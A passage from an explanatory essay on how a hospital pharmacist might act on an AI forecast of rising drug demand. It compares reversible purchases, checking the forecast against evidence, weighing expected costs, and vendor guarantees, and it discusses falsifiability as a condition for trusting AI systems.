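The pharmacist could make the decision reversible. If the supplier agrees to take back unopened packs for a $400 fee paid in advance, a wrong forecast costs $400 instead of $4,000. The fee is worth paying if the forecast has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. This works only if the mistake shows up before the return deadline, and many actions can't be undone, such as giving a patient a drug that turns out to be harmful.

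The pharmacist can also treat the forecast as a hypothesis. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a process's reliability as giving people "defeasible reasons", which are reasons that new evidence can override, to act on its outputs and use them in further deliberation. The pharmacist might ask the wards whether they are already seeing more infections. This takes an afternoon and may not settle the question. Somebody who has just read "20% more" may also interpret vague answers as support for the forecast.

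A third option is to believe the forecast only to a degree. If the pharmacist gives it a 60% chance and otherwise expects no increase, buying the extra packs wastes $1,600 on average, while not buying them costs $12,000 on average. Buying is better whenever the chance is above about 17%, so the pharmacist doesn't need to know whether the forecast is right. But the pharmacist needs some basis for the 60%, such as the model's record on similar forecasts. People also tend to drop hedges when they repeat a claim, so the hospital's director may hear only that demand will rise by 20%.

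Finally, somebody else can agree to take responsibility for errors. Suppose a company sells the forecast and promises to cover the $4,000 loss from unneeded packs. If such forecasts are wrong 40% of the time, the company has to charge at least $1,600 to break even. The hospital saves nothing on average, but it avoids a sudden loss, and the company has a reason to improve its forecasts. Money may not make up for harm to patients, though, and the promise works only if people can eventually show that the claim was wrong. Marchal and colleagues include falsifiability among the conditions for trusting AI systems. The dispensing records will show in spring whether the forecast was right. But nobody could ever disprove a claim that the hospital would have run out last winter under its old rule, so the company could guarantee that claim without risk.
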